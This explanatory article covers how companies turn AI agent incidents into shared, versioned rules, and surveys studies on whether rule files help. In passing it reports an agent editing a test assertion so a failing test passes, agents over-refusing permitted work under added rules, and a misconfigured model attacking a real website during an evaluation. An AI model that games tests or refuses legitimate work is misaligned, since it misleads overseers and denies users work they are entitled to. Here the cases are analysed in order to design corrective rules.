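# Versioned organisational memory for AI agents: turning incident lessons into rules that later agents inherit

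## What an AI agent carries over from one job to the next

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a file or sending a payment. Companies now give agents work that employees used to do, and some of that work goes wrong. An agent doesn't remember an expensive mistake on its next job, as an employee usually would, so the company has to put the lesson in text or code outside the model, where it will reach the next agent. Versioned organisational memory is a collection of these lessons that all of a company's agents share, with a history of every change.

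An *incident* is an event in which an agent, or a person relying on one, causes or nearly causes harm that should not recur. A *lesson* is a statement, drawn from an incident, of what to do differently and when. A *rule* is a lesson that someone has put into a form that agents read, or that constrains them whether or not they read it. Most measurements of how well rules work come from coding agents, which write and change software, so the results may not hold for agents that answer customers or move money.

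Suppose a shop owes 14 customers a refund of $40 each, and its refund agent sends the number 40 to the payment interface for each one. The interface takes amounts in cents, so it reports success but pays each customer only $0.40, leaving them $554.40 short in total. A support worker reads the complaints, finds the cause and tells the agent in its chat that amounts are in cents, so $40 is 4000. The agent gets refunds right for the rest of that chat. But the agent that handles the first refund request the next day will send 40 again unless something outside the model has changed.

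### Why the model does not learn

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Running the model doesn't change them. They change when the developer trains and releases a new version, and a company that rents the model has little say over when that happens or what goes into it. A company with access to the weights could in principle retrain the model after each incident. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains that many don't because retraining takes infrastructure, risks "catastrophic forgetting" (the new training damages abilities the model already had), and requires another round of evaluation and safety testing for every update.

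A better model is unlikely to solve this either, because the use of cents is specific to this shop's interface. A stronger model might guess cents, since many payment interfaces use them, or might check first, but it would still start without that fact. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) make the general point about agents that handle purchases and invoices, which is that a general-purpose model lacks information about a company's policies, systems and ways of dealing with exceptions.

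An agent appears to learn during a job because of its context window, the text the model receives each time it produces a reply. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. It also includes the support worker's correction, which is why the agent gets the remaining refunds right. But each new session, or separate run of the agent, starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

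UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of slides for a programming course, includes an example. On Monday a person tells a coding agent that students on Windows cannot run one of the project's commands. The agent proposes a line that uses Git, the version-control program, to find the project's top folder. That line causes the bug, because on Windows it produces a path that Python can't find. Fixing it takes forty minutes, including one wrong repair and one revert. On Wednesday, in the same project, the person asks for the same command in a new assignment, and the agent writes the same line again.

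An agent can lose information even before a job ends. When their context windows fill up, many agents replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, an instruction that someone gave only in conversation can be lost this way, but the program rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that are supposed to improve with experience, has a compact way of writing all this. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the software around the model keeps between sessions, and e for the experience of a job. Learning is an update U that can in general change both θ and s. With a frozen model it reduces to

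$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

A job leaves the model's weights unchanged and can change only s. If nobody writes anything into s, the agent that starts job n + 1 is the same agent that started job n. Because a model's output varies, the agent may not repeat a mistake on every run, but it will make it about as often as before. In the refund case, e contained a $554.40 loss and a correct explanation of it, but s did not change.

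An agent can improve on repeated tasks when the text stored outside its model changes, even if the model's weights do not. Tablan and colleagues put agents through 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. One version could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing from round to round, so its success rate stayed flat. Another version received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and used it to write a short rule in an outside store. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, that version solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, with no change to the weights. The conditions were favourable: the same tasks came back every round, the corrections were always right, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The test still shows that such improvement is possible, but not whether it lasts. *Memory-Centric Continual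 Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents still cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

### What survives the end of a session

The usual word for everything around the model that shapes its work is the *harness*. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them coding agents, and start from the equation "agent = model + harness". They find seven parts in the harness:

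- a loop that alternates between calling the model and carrying out the action it chose
- the connection to the model, which also assembles the prompt
- the tools
- the management of memory and context
- permissions and other safety controls
- the coordination of sub-agents, which take on pieces of a task
- extension points, where users add material of their own

The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, covers the list in roughly 100 lines of code and has no sub-agents. The largest have hundreds of thousands of lines or more. All of them consist of ordinary software and text, and a company can edit much of it on the day of an incident.

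What the next agent inherits depends on where in the harness a lesson is stored. The details in the table are from Claude Code, but most coding agents have something similar.

| Part | What it holds | In the next session | Can the model disregard it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Requests, corrections, tool results | Absent | – |
| Rule file | General instructions, in a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Loads at the start | Yes |
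| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task | Loads when that task comes up | Yes |
| Memory store | Notes that agents read and sometimes write | An index loads at the start, the rest on demand | Yes |
| Tools | The functions an agent can call, with their descriptions | Same as before | It can misuse them |
| Automatic check | Code that blocks or flags an action, such as a test or a hook (a script that runs at a fixed point) | Runs again | No |
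| Permissions | Which tools, files and commands the agent may use | Apply again | No |

Anthropic describes its rule files and memory notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and is meant to follow them, but compliance isn't guaranteed. A hook or permission setting applies regardless of the model's output.

The support worker's correction appeared only in the conversation. A record of that conversation probably still exists, since harnesses commonly save a *trace* of each run, with its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. But the next session doesn't load the trace, so someone has to read it before anyone can learn from it.

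A lesson that outlasts the session may still not reach other agents if it is stored in only one place. Claude Code can write notes for itself when a user corrects it, and it keeps them on the machine where it ran. Mastykarz describes the result in a 2026 essay on agents and company knowledge. A developer tells an agent that new applications should use one programming interface and not another. That developer's agent may get it right from then on, but a colleague's agent makes the old recommendation the next day, and the colleague has to correct it again. If the shop runs refund agents on five machines and only one machine has the note, the agents on the other four still send 40.

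### Organisational memory before agents

Companies had a version of this problem long before they had agents, because employees leave and take what they know with them. Management researchers study it as organisational memory. The standard work is a 1991 article by Walsh and Ungson, which more than 300 articles had cited by 2010 (Anderson and Sun, 2010, *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*). Walsh and Ungson define organisational memory, at its simplest, as stored information from an organisation's past that "can be brought to bear on present decisions". They locate it in the recollections of individuals, in culture, in the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, in the organisation's structure and in the physical workplace. Scholars have disagreed about whether an organisation can have a memory literally or only metaphorically. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How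 do organizations remember?*, note that the 1991 article cites no quantitative study and that few researchers had run one since. In their survey of 122 respondents from firms with several units, writing knowledge down was associated with stronger organisational memory.

In a firm staffed by people, much of the memory is in employees' heads, so a gap in the manual does limited harm when a colleague knows the answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, which draws on interviews about 22 company projects, reports that someone who needs an answer is roughly five times as likely to ask a friend or colleague as to look elsewhere. An agent starts a job with no memory of earlier ones and can ask a colleague only if the harness gives it a way to. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for writing documents, places memory in the system as a whole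 and none in the individual agent. An agent therefore depends on what the company has written down or built into its equipment. As an example of knowledge built into equipment, the MIT article describes how McDonald's designed machines that make it almost impossible to overcook a hamburger.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues apply the term "organisational memory" to agents, using it to mean a shared layer of knowledge about how to do the company's work, which agents can use and people govern. They argue that sharing this knowledge makes it easier to maintain. Suppose a company accepts invoices that differ from the order by up to €250, and then lowers the limit to €100. If every agent has its own prompt, somebody must find and change each copy, and any agent whose copy is missed will keep accepting €200 discrepancies. A single shared rule needs only one edit, but a mistake in that edit affects every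 agent, which is a reason for the human governance Kirchdorfer and colleagues ask for.

### The post-incident review

Before anyone can write down a lesson, someone has to find out what happened. Software companies do this in a post-incident review, or postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running reliable services, describes a postmortem as a written record of the incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Its list of common triggers includes data loss and monitoring failures. The refund incident would qualify as a monitoring failure, since customers noticed the error before any of the shop's systems did.

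Google wants these reviews to be blameless. The record still sets out the actions that led to the incident, but it assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had. The practice comes from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. Its rationale is that people who expect punishment keep quiet about problems, so the organisation can't fix them. The chapter also states that "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". Google credits the practice with fewer outages, though it gives no figures.

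The same reasoning applies even more strongly to agents. The model is the one component the shop can't change, so a review can't stop at "the model got the units wrong". It also has to establish what the agent had been told about units and why 14 wrong payments went through before anyone noticed. The engineer who connected the agent to the payment interface and the support worker who traced the complaints can answer those questions, and they will be more forthcoming if their answers won't be held against them.

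The work then runs in this order:

1. Draw a lesson from the incident, with the trace as evidence.
2. Choose a form for it, such as a line in a rule file, a skill, an automatic check or a change to the tool itself.
3. Store the rule with its version history and its *provenance* (which incident it came from, who or what wrote it, who approved it), and deliver it to the agents that need it.
4. Test it by *replay*, which means running the old task again with and without the rule. Watch for *over-refusal*, where an agent declines or abandons work that it had permission to do and could have done safely.
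5. Keep it current. Written guidance and the facts move apart over time, which is *drift*, and a rule that no longer applies needs *retirement*: it goes out of use and its record stays.
6. Correct it if it turns out to be wrong, or if someone planted it.
7. Settle who approves the rule, who owns it and who answers for it.

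## From an incident to a usable lesson

Whether the refund incident needs a rule, and what the rule should contain, depends on the text in the model's context window when it produced the number 40. If the payment tool's description gave the unit as cents, the agent had that information and failed to use it. If it gave no unit, the agent guessed. The payment records look the same in both cases, so a reviewer can tell which happened only if the shop kept the context window text.

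### What to keep after an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need three kinds of material: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered input from 23 experts on security incidents and put more weight on memory and permissions. For a company that wants to learn from its own incidents, the combined list comes to roughly this:

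- the full trace, including the system prompt, the arguments of every tool call and any reasoning text the model produced
- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies
- the versions of the prompts and harness code, with a log of recent changes
- the tools' versions and descriptions, and the state of the systems behind them before and after the run
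- the rule files, skills and memory notes that the agent loaded, and anything it wrote to memory
- the permissions the agent had, the ones it used, and any approvals that people gave
- the date and time on the machine where the agent ran

The record of loaded rules lets a reviewer tell whether the relevant rule didn't exist, never reached the agent, or reached it and made no difference. Memory notes are easy to lose because an agent can rewrite them after the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend noting the version of any outside data and keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can change.

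A detail as small as the date spoiled part of one experiment. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) kept a ledger of 118 agent failures in one personal repository and replayed five of them in copies of the old files. The agent took the date from the computer's clock, so deadlines in the old files looked imminent. Under one of the repository's own skills, agents are supposed to put off non-essential work when a deadline is close, and the agent declined the task in 7 of the 30 main runs.

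Deciding how long to keep all this is harder, because traces contain customers' details. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for the logs it covers. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack that built up in small steps.

### The missing fields in a post-mortem template

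An ordinary post-mortem template has no heading for much of this evidence. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP02 Establish operational knowledge management systems*, guidance for companies that run agents, lists a timeline, the root cause, the steps that resolved the incident and measures to prevent another. A careful author could include the model version or the loaded memory notes under one of those headings, but nothing prompts anyone to look for them.

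*The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes an operations agent that read the runbook (the written procedure) for a stuck queue, matched the symptoms to a different problem, and ran the recovery script for that problem. In the post-mortem's "root cause" field, the engineer wrote that the runbook was incorrect, although it was not. The follow-up work was to tighten the runbook's wording and add a confirmation prompt to the script. The post calls both changes useless. Rewording a correct runbook does not address the agent's misreading of the situation, but "useless" seems too strong for the prompt, since the same post later recommends human approval for destructive recovery plans.

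The post proposes four extra fields: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, which signal it missed, and what change to its context or tools would have led to the right inference. For the refund incident, the entries would be "amounts are in dollars", "amounts are in cents", "the unit", and "put the unit in the tool's description". The post also proposes copying the agent's inference word for word from the trace. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its output. The tool calls and their results are firmer evidence.

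### Five causes and their fixes

The same symptom can have causes that need unrelated repairs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), which classifies 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, gives the example of a tool call that keeps failing. The agent may be ignoring the error message and trying again, which calls for retry limits and better recovery logic. Or the request may be valid but the outside service has changed or gone down, in which case the company needs to track that service's versions.

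Incidents can largely be sorted by asking whether the agent already had all the information it needed at that step, a question from *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026). *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides the possible answers further, into missing essential information, wrong or misleading information, relevant information the agent overlooked, and instructions it didn't follow. The table applies this kind of sorting to an agent that handles refunds.

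| Cause | What the evidence would show | Repair | New written rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nothing in the context gave the unit | Supply the fact | Yes, unless the tool's description can carry it |
| Out-of-date knowledge | A note gave the unit as dollars, which was right for the old interface | Correct or remove the note | No |
| Excess permission | The agent's job was to answer questions, but it could also send refunds | Take the permission away | No |
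| Ambiguous request | The customer asked for "some money back" and the agent chose $40 | Get the missing detail | Sometimes, on when to ask |
| Rare slip | The context gave the unit, and repeat runs send 4000 | A check in code if the slip is costly | Usually not |

Outdated knowledge is easy to mistake for missing knowledge, because in both cases the agent lacked the correct information. Adding a correct rule while leaving the old note in place would give the next agent two conflicting statements. Stale documentation was the largest class of failure in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, with 48 of the 118 failures, although 35 of those 48 came from audits on a single day. Of all 118 failures, 57 needed only a correction to the affected document or record, 38 led to a fix in code, and 23 led to a new or edited written rule.

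False information about the environment works the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on security evaluations in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. A rule against attacking real websites would have done little good while the instructions described every website as simulated, so the repair was to fix the connection.

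A failure on an ambiguous request can justify a new rule, but "always ask" is too broad. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents hold back when they should, catalogues failures in 25 cases. Some agents picked a value for a missing detail without asking. Another asked for information that was already in its context. A narrower rule, such as asking for the amount when the request doesn't give one, addresses the missing detail without adding questions to complete requests.

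Reviewers can easily be too quick to call a failure a slip. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) compared written descriptions of 142 failures and their causes from a 500-task run in which the agent adapted as it went. Of these failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure. The other 27 had no later match, but a failure near the end of the run had few later tasks in which a match could occur. The comparison used a similarity score, so the exact share depends on the cutoff.

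The direct way to identify a slip is to rerun the task from the same starting point, but a few reruns aren't enough. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of ten, three reruns will all avoid the mistake about 73% of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

Many incidents have several causes, and in the refund incident poor monitoring was one of them. tianpan.co recommends recording how much the agent, the tool, the data and the handover to people each contributed, so that each repair addresses the right cause.

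### When not to write a rule

Even a real gap in the agent's knowledge may not need a new rule. Much of *Editing Agent Instructions*, a guide from the open-source project verl-omni, is about what to leave out. It tells editors to try the task without the rule first and to write nothing if the agent already gets it right. For a one-off incident, it recommends a code-level fix, such as a test or lint rule, over a new instruction. Editors should also search the existing guides for rules that already cover the case or contradict the new one, and link to other tools' documentation instead of copying it.

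The guide lists "reactive accumulation", or adding a rule after every incident without removing any, as a mistake in itself. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, for example, the policy required a rule or a code check for every agent mistake that could plausibly happen again, and the total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days.

These criteria barely cover how bad the incident was, which ought to matter. It's enough to record a one-off formatting error, but a $4,000 payment to the wrong person probably deserves a check in code, even if it happened only once and nobody can reproduce it.

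### How AgentGuard turns a failure into a rule

Once a reviewer has decided that a written rule is the right response, the rule still has to be written. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) sets out a procedure for coding agents that starts with the trace of a failed run. Dai and Wang describe the procedure as automatic, but human reviewers had already marked one abnormal action in each trace, so the procedure did not have to find the mistake.

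The procedure turns each marked trace into a finding with five parts:

$$\text{finding} = (\text{context}, \text{action}, \text{outcome}, \text{support}, \text{stage})$$

In their example, an agent is asked to fix a bug in a program without changing the tests. A test fails because of the bug. Instead of fixing the program, the agent edits the test's assertion, the line that holds the expected result. The bug remains, and the test no longer catches it. A finding is usable only if the trace shows the action, its outcome and the supporting evidence. A general summary such as "the agent was careless with tests" doesn't qualify.

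The finding then becomes a rule, also with five parts:

$$r = (\text{When}, \text{DoNot}, \text{Unless}, \text{Instead}, \text{ApplyAt})$$

| Part of the finding | In the example | Field of the rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The request and the failing test | When | The task is to fix the program, and a test exposes the bug |
| Action | Editing the assertion | DoNot | Edit the assertion to get past the failure |
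| – | – | Unless | The task explicitly asks for a correction to the test |
| Outcome | A weaker test and an unfixed bug | Instead | Fix the program and run the test again |
| Stage | Changing and validating the project | ApplyAt | The same stage |
| Support | The request, the test output and the record of file changes | Linked to the rule as evidence | – |

The *Unless* field states when a task would permit the same action, and it stays empty if there is no such case. It has no counterpart in the finding. The *Instead* field gives the smallest alternative that avoids the bad outcome and still lets the agent finish the job. File names, paths and error messages may be made more general only if the rule still applies in the same cases.

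Many findings produce nearly the same rule, so the procedure consolidates them until nothing changes. It merges two rules and pools their evidence if they apply at the same stage, forbid the same action under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. It replaces a specific rule with a general one only if the general rule covers the same cases without restricting additional legitimate work, and it carries over the specific rule's exceptions. Rules stay separate, or get more precise conditions, if the same apparent action needs different responses, because a merged rule would be wrong in one of the situations. For example, an agent that finds a file missing should report the problem if the file was supposed to contain the customer's data, but it can create the file if it was only the destination for a log.

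Each surviving rule must pass four tests:

- It is grounded, meaning that trace evidence supports it.
- It is observable, meaning that the agent can recognise the situation before it acts.
- It is actionable, meaning that it offers a clear alternative.
- It is non-interfering, meaning that it leaves legitimate work alone.

An agent usually can't tell when it is about to break the rule "Don't introduce bugs." It can easily tell when it is about to break "Don't edit tests," but that rule interferes with every task that is supposed to change a test.

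### What the rules did in testing

Dai and Wang started from 642 documented failures across 382 tasks and held back 100 of the tasks for evaluation. They condensed the findings from the 461 traces covering the other 282 tasks into 15 rules in five groups, covering areas such as running commands, changing the project and reporting results. The agent loads only the rules for the kind of work at hand. These rules are instructions in its context and cannot block an action.

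Each evaluation task contained one planted problem among otherwise legitimate steps. The problem was an unsafe request, a nonexistent command or file, or an instruction too ambiguous to carry out without asking a question. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without, for a total of 300 runs in each condition. Three reviewers judged all the runs.

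| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A run counted as a full success if the agent took no abnormal action, responded correctly to the planted problem, and completed all the legitimate work that remained safe and possible. The full success rate rose by 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 21.7). The rules added about 2.5% to the cost of a run.

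That gain came with over-refusal. With the rules, the agent refused or abandoned work it should have done in 58 of 300 runs. Dai and Wang note that the seven-point fall in completed legitimate work is not statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain, so the data are also compatible with a substantial loss. The reviewers examined each run and attributed a safety gain to the rules in 129 runs and a loss of legitimate work in 55. In 29 runs they found both. Dai and Wang think the agent needs to get better at continuing with the rest of a task after a rule has stopped one step.

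It isn't clear how far the results carry over to a company's own agents. The evaluation used one small model and one repository, the Python library Click. Every task had a planted problem. Most ordinary tasks don't, so the rules would help less often, and the study doesn't measure how often they would make an agent refuse a task with nothing wrong in it. The reviewers could also see the rules in the traces, so they knew which arm they were judging. They agreed closely before settling their differences (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a shared expectation could have biased them all in the same direction.

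The comparison also doesn't show how much the lessons themselves contributed, because Dai and Wang tested their 15 rules against no rules, but not against 15 generic warnings of the same length. That second test would have been useful, since randomly sampled rules did about as well as rules chosen by people in a study by Zhang and colleagues that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites.

### The refund lesson in five fields

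Suppose the trace shows that nothing in the agent's context gave the unit. The finding is then straightforward. The context is a request for a $40 refund, the action is sending 40, and the outcome is a payment of $0.40 with a report of success. The tool call and the payment record support it, and the stage is the refund call. In Dai and Wang's format, the rule could look like this:

| Field | Refund rule |
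|---|---|
| When | The agent is about to send a refund in US dollars through the shop's payment interface |
| DoNot | Send the figure unchanged as the amount |
| Unless | The figure came from the payment interface, which already gives amounts in cents |
| Instead | Convert dollars to cents ($40 becomes 4000), then compare the amount in the response with the sum owed before reporting success |
| ApplyAt | Just before the refund call, and again when the response arrives |

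The support worker's correction could also have become a much shorter rule, "multiply refund amounts by 100", which would have prevented the original incident. But this rule fails when a customer wants a full refund and the agent looks up the original charge, which the interface returns as 4000. The agent would multiply that to 400,000 and request a refund of $4,000 instead of $40. Across 14 customers, that is $56,000 instead of $560. If the interface rejects refunds larger than the original charge, it would block the payments, and the customers would get nothing until someone investigated. The word *unless* in the longer rule prevents this because it makes the agent check where the figure came from before converting it.

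The 14 failed refunds would not have revealed that exception, because the agent started from a dollar figure in all of them. An engineer who knows the interface has to supply it, or a reviewer who also reads traces of successful refunds. The restriction to US dollars in the *When* field comes from similar knowledge. The yen has no cents, so payment interfaces commonly take yen amounts as they are, and multiplying them by 100 would be wrong too.

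### Generalising from one event

The refund rule drops some details of the incident, such as the customers' names and the sum of $40, and keeps others, such as the currency and the interface. A rule that kept the sum would cover only $40 refunds, while one that dropped the interface would become "always convert amounts to cents", which would corrupt the figures in any accounting system that works in dollars.

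Agents that write their own lessons often get them wrong. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from failed tasks, then checked the agents' updates by hand. Depending on the model, method and benchmark, between 25% and 53% of the reviewed updates blamed the wrong cause. Between 20% and 35% lost a condition or were worded with more certainty than the evidence allowed. In one example, "go back before a new search" became an instruction to always go back from a results page. The agents were not told whether they had succeeded, so a company investigating a known incident has more information than they did.

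More careful review fixes only part of this. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents solved somewhat more of the tasks they had originally failed. But in four of five configurations, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Learning from successful runs helped more on new tasks, which is another reason to read some successful runs before writing a rule.

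A single incident can also lead to a rule that is too broad. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that responds to an agent's incident and then has the agent write a rule to block similar ones. In the paper's example, an agent copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, and the resulting rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. The rule would prevent a repeat, but it applies whether or not a file is sensitive, so it would also stop an agent from copying a harmless template.

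Rules that apply too widely can do harm even when the agent is free to ignore them. *Sentry* (2026) examined lessons about past failures that stayed in an agent's context throughout each task. It built up the lessons on 50 tasks and tested them on 50 others. On average, the lessons did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. The same lessons worked better if the agent saw them only after the failure had appeared. This supports a narrow *When* and a specific *ApplyAt*, though for refunds the reminder has to come before the payment, because by the time the failure appears the money has gone.

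Dai and Wang had 461 findings to consolidate, about 31 for each final rule, so they could see which details varied from case to case. The shop has 14 bad payments, but they share a single cause, so they count as one finding. The shop would be safer limiting the rule to dollar refunds through this interface and recording the incident and the model version with it. If an agent later underpays a supplier through the same interface, the shop will have a second finding and a good reason to change "refund" to "payment".

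## Choosing between written rules, automatic checks and other fixes

Now that the shop has written down its refund lesson, the obvious next step is to paste it into the refund agents' rule file. The shop could instead put the lesson in a skill, write code that blocks a wrong amount, take away the agents' permission to send refunds, or change the payment tool. In principle, a developer could also train the next model on the lesson.

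| Form | Cost | Reach | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a rule file | Minutes to write, then a little text in every session | Every session that loads the file | The model can disregard it | The agent forgets it or applies it in the wrong place |
| Skill | Slightly more to write, little text until an agent needs it | Sessions in which the agent loads it | The model can disregard it | The agent never loads it |
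| Automatic check | Engineering time and upkeep | Every action the code can inspect | Blocks or flags the action whatever the model decides | False alarms, and cases the code doesn't cover |
| Removed permission | Minutes to set | Every agent with that setting | Rules the action out | Legitimate work stops too |
| Changed tool | Engineering time, and fixes to other programs that use the tool | Every agent that uses the tool | Can make the mistake impossible | Agents can still reach the old version |
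| Training | High, and needs access to the weights | Every job the new model does | Makes a behaviour likelier, without a guarantee | Damage to other abilities, or a fact that later changes |

Researchers have mostly measured rule files and, less often, automatic checks. The entries for tools and training are based on how those fixes work, because experiments comparing them with written rules are lacking.

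### Whether rule files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 Python tasks. 300 tasks came from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real GitHub issues, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written rule files. An attempt succeeded if the project's tests passed afterwards. Rule files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the others, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant. However, the generated files raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

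Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that rule files had no measurable effect on success. The study covered 288 runs on tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a rule file and 55.6% with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri also tried giving the agents a short hint and a set of topic pages to open when needed, which is close to how a skill works. Claude Code then passed 55.6% and Codex 52.9%, but for two of the projects the pages held far more material than the rule file, so the test didn't isolate the effect of how the material was delivered.

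Khatri then looked at the runs that had almost passed. One task needed a program to refresh its login token before the token expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. This was a poor design choice that no fact about the project would have corrected. If most failures are like this, a rule file can prevent few of them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They selected 58 SWE-bench tasks that Claude Code solved in one or two of three attempts, then ran each task with no rules and with seven kinds of rule file. The agent solved 50.0% without rules and 63.8% with a curated set of good-practice rules. It solved the same share with three rule files drawn at random from GitHub. Even with files whose sentences had been shuffled, it did better than with no rules. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of instructions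 makes the model work more carefully.

That 50.0% baseline may have been low by chance, however. No single rule file beat it by a statistically significant margin, and all seven comparisons used the same set of no-rule runs. In the next experiment, runs without rules scored 60.3% on the same 58 tasks, higher than four of the seven rule files had scored.

The tie between random and curated rules is also weak evidence about lessons from incidents, because the curated rules were general advice, such as "handle edge cases". Zhang and colleagues left project-specific rules out of that set, although these made up 64.9% of the rules they collected from GitHub. The unit a payment interface uses is project-specific, and a randomly chosen rule file would almost never contain it.

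The study's other well-known finding is that prohibitions helped. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 curated rules one at a time and reran 35 tasks. Success fell when they removed any of three rules, all of which were prohibitions. Four other rules seemed harmful, and all four told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style. The other 11 made little difference. Removing the rule against refactoring unrelated code lost seven tasks, but removing the other two prohibitions lost only three and two. SWE-bench also favours small, targeted changes, which suits a rule against extra work. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. For refunds, a rule that only prohibited sending dollar figures would not give the agent a correct way to pay, which is why Dai and Wang's format pairs *DoNot* with *Instead*.

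### Time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured effort rather than success. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. The median run time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds without the file to 70 with it. Median output, counted in tokens (the chunks of text that models process), fell by 16.6%. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure they were real attempts, but didn't test whether the code worked.

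This is hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, since both studies included Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Output tokens fell in the Lulla study, but the median total, which includes everything the model reads, rose by about 1%. The tasks also differed in size. Lulla and colleagues allowed at most 100 changed lines, while the changes in the new tasks from Gloaguen and colleagues averaged 119.

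Whether a rule file speeds up or slows down an agent that follows it probably also depends on the file's instructions. One project in Khatri's study had a rule file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file loaded, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished in 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents ran more tests and read more files when they had a rule file.

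### Whether agents follow written rules

A lesson from an incident is usually meant to produce one particular behaviour, so the share of runs in which the agent behaves that way is a more useful measure than overall success. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which agents had to extend a program whose existing code contradicted the rule. All six of its endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests) followed the opposite convention to the one the researchers wanted. Without guidance, none of 60 runs used the wanted convention. With a written rule, 59 did. With only a code example, 38 did, and that result depended heavily on the model. In separate trials, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was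 in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the rule file.

Compliance figures mean less if the agent would have behaved the same way without the rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, therefore labels its rules by whether they go with or against the model's usual habits. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided the problem by telling Claude Code to begin every function with a comment that it never writes unprompted. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the rule file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance, though the evidence for no effect is firmer for length and contradiction than for position and number of files.

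Within sessions, the odds that the agent would include the comment did fall, by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, although the decline was uneven and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. A rule that has to hold throughout a long job may therefore need a reminder or a check near the end. Including a comment is also a very easy rule to follow, and a rule that takes judgement could fail in ways this test wouldn't detect.

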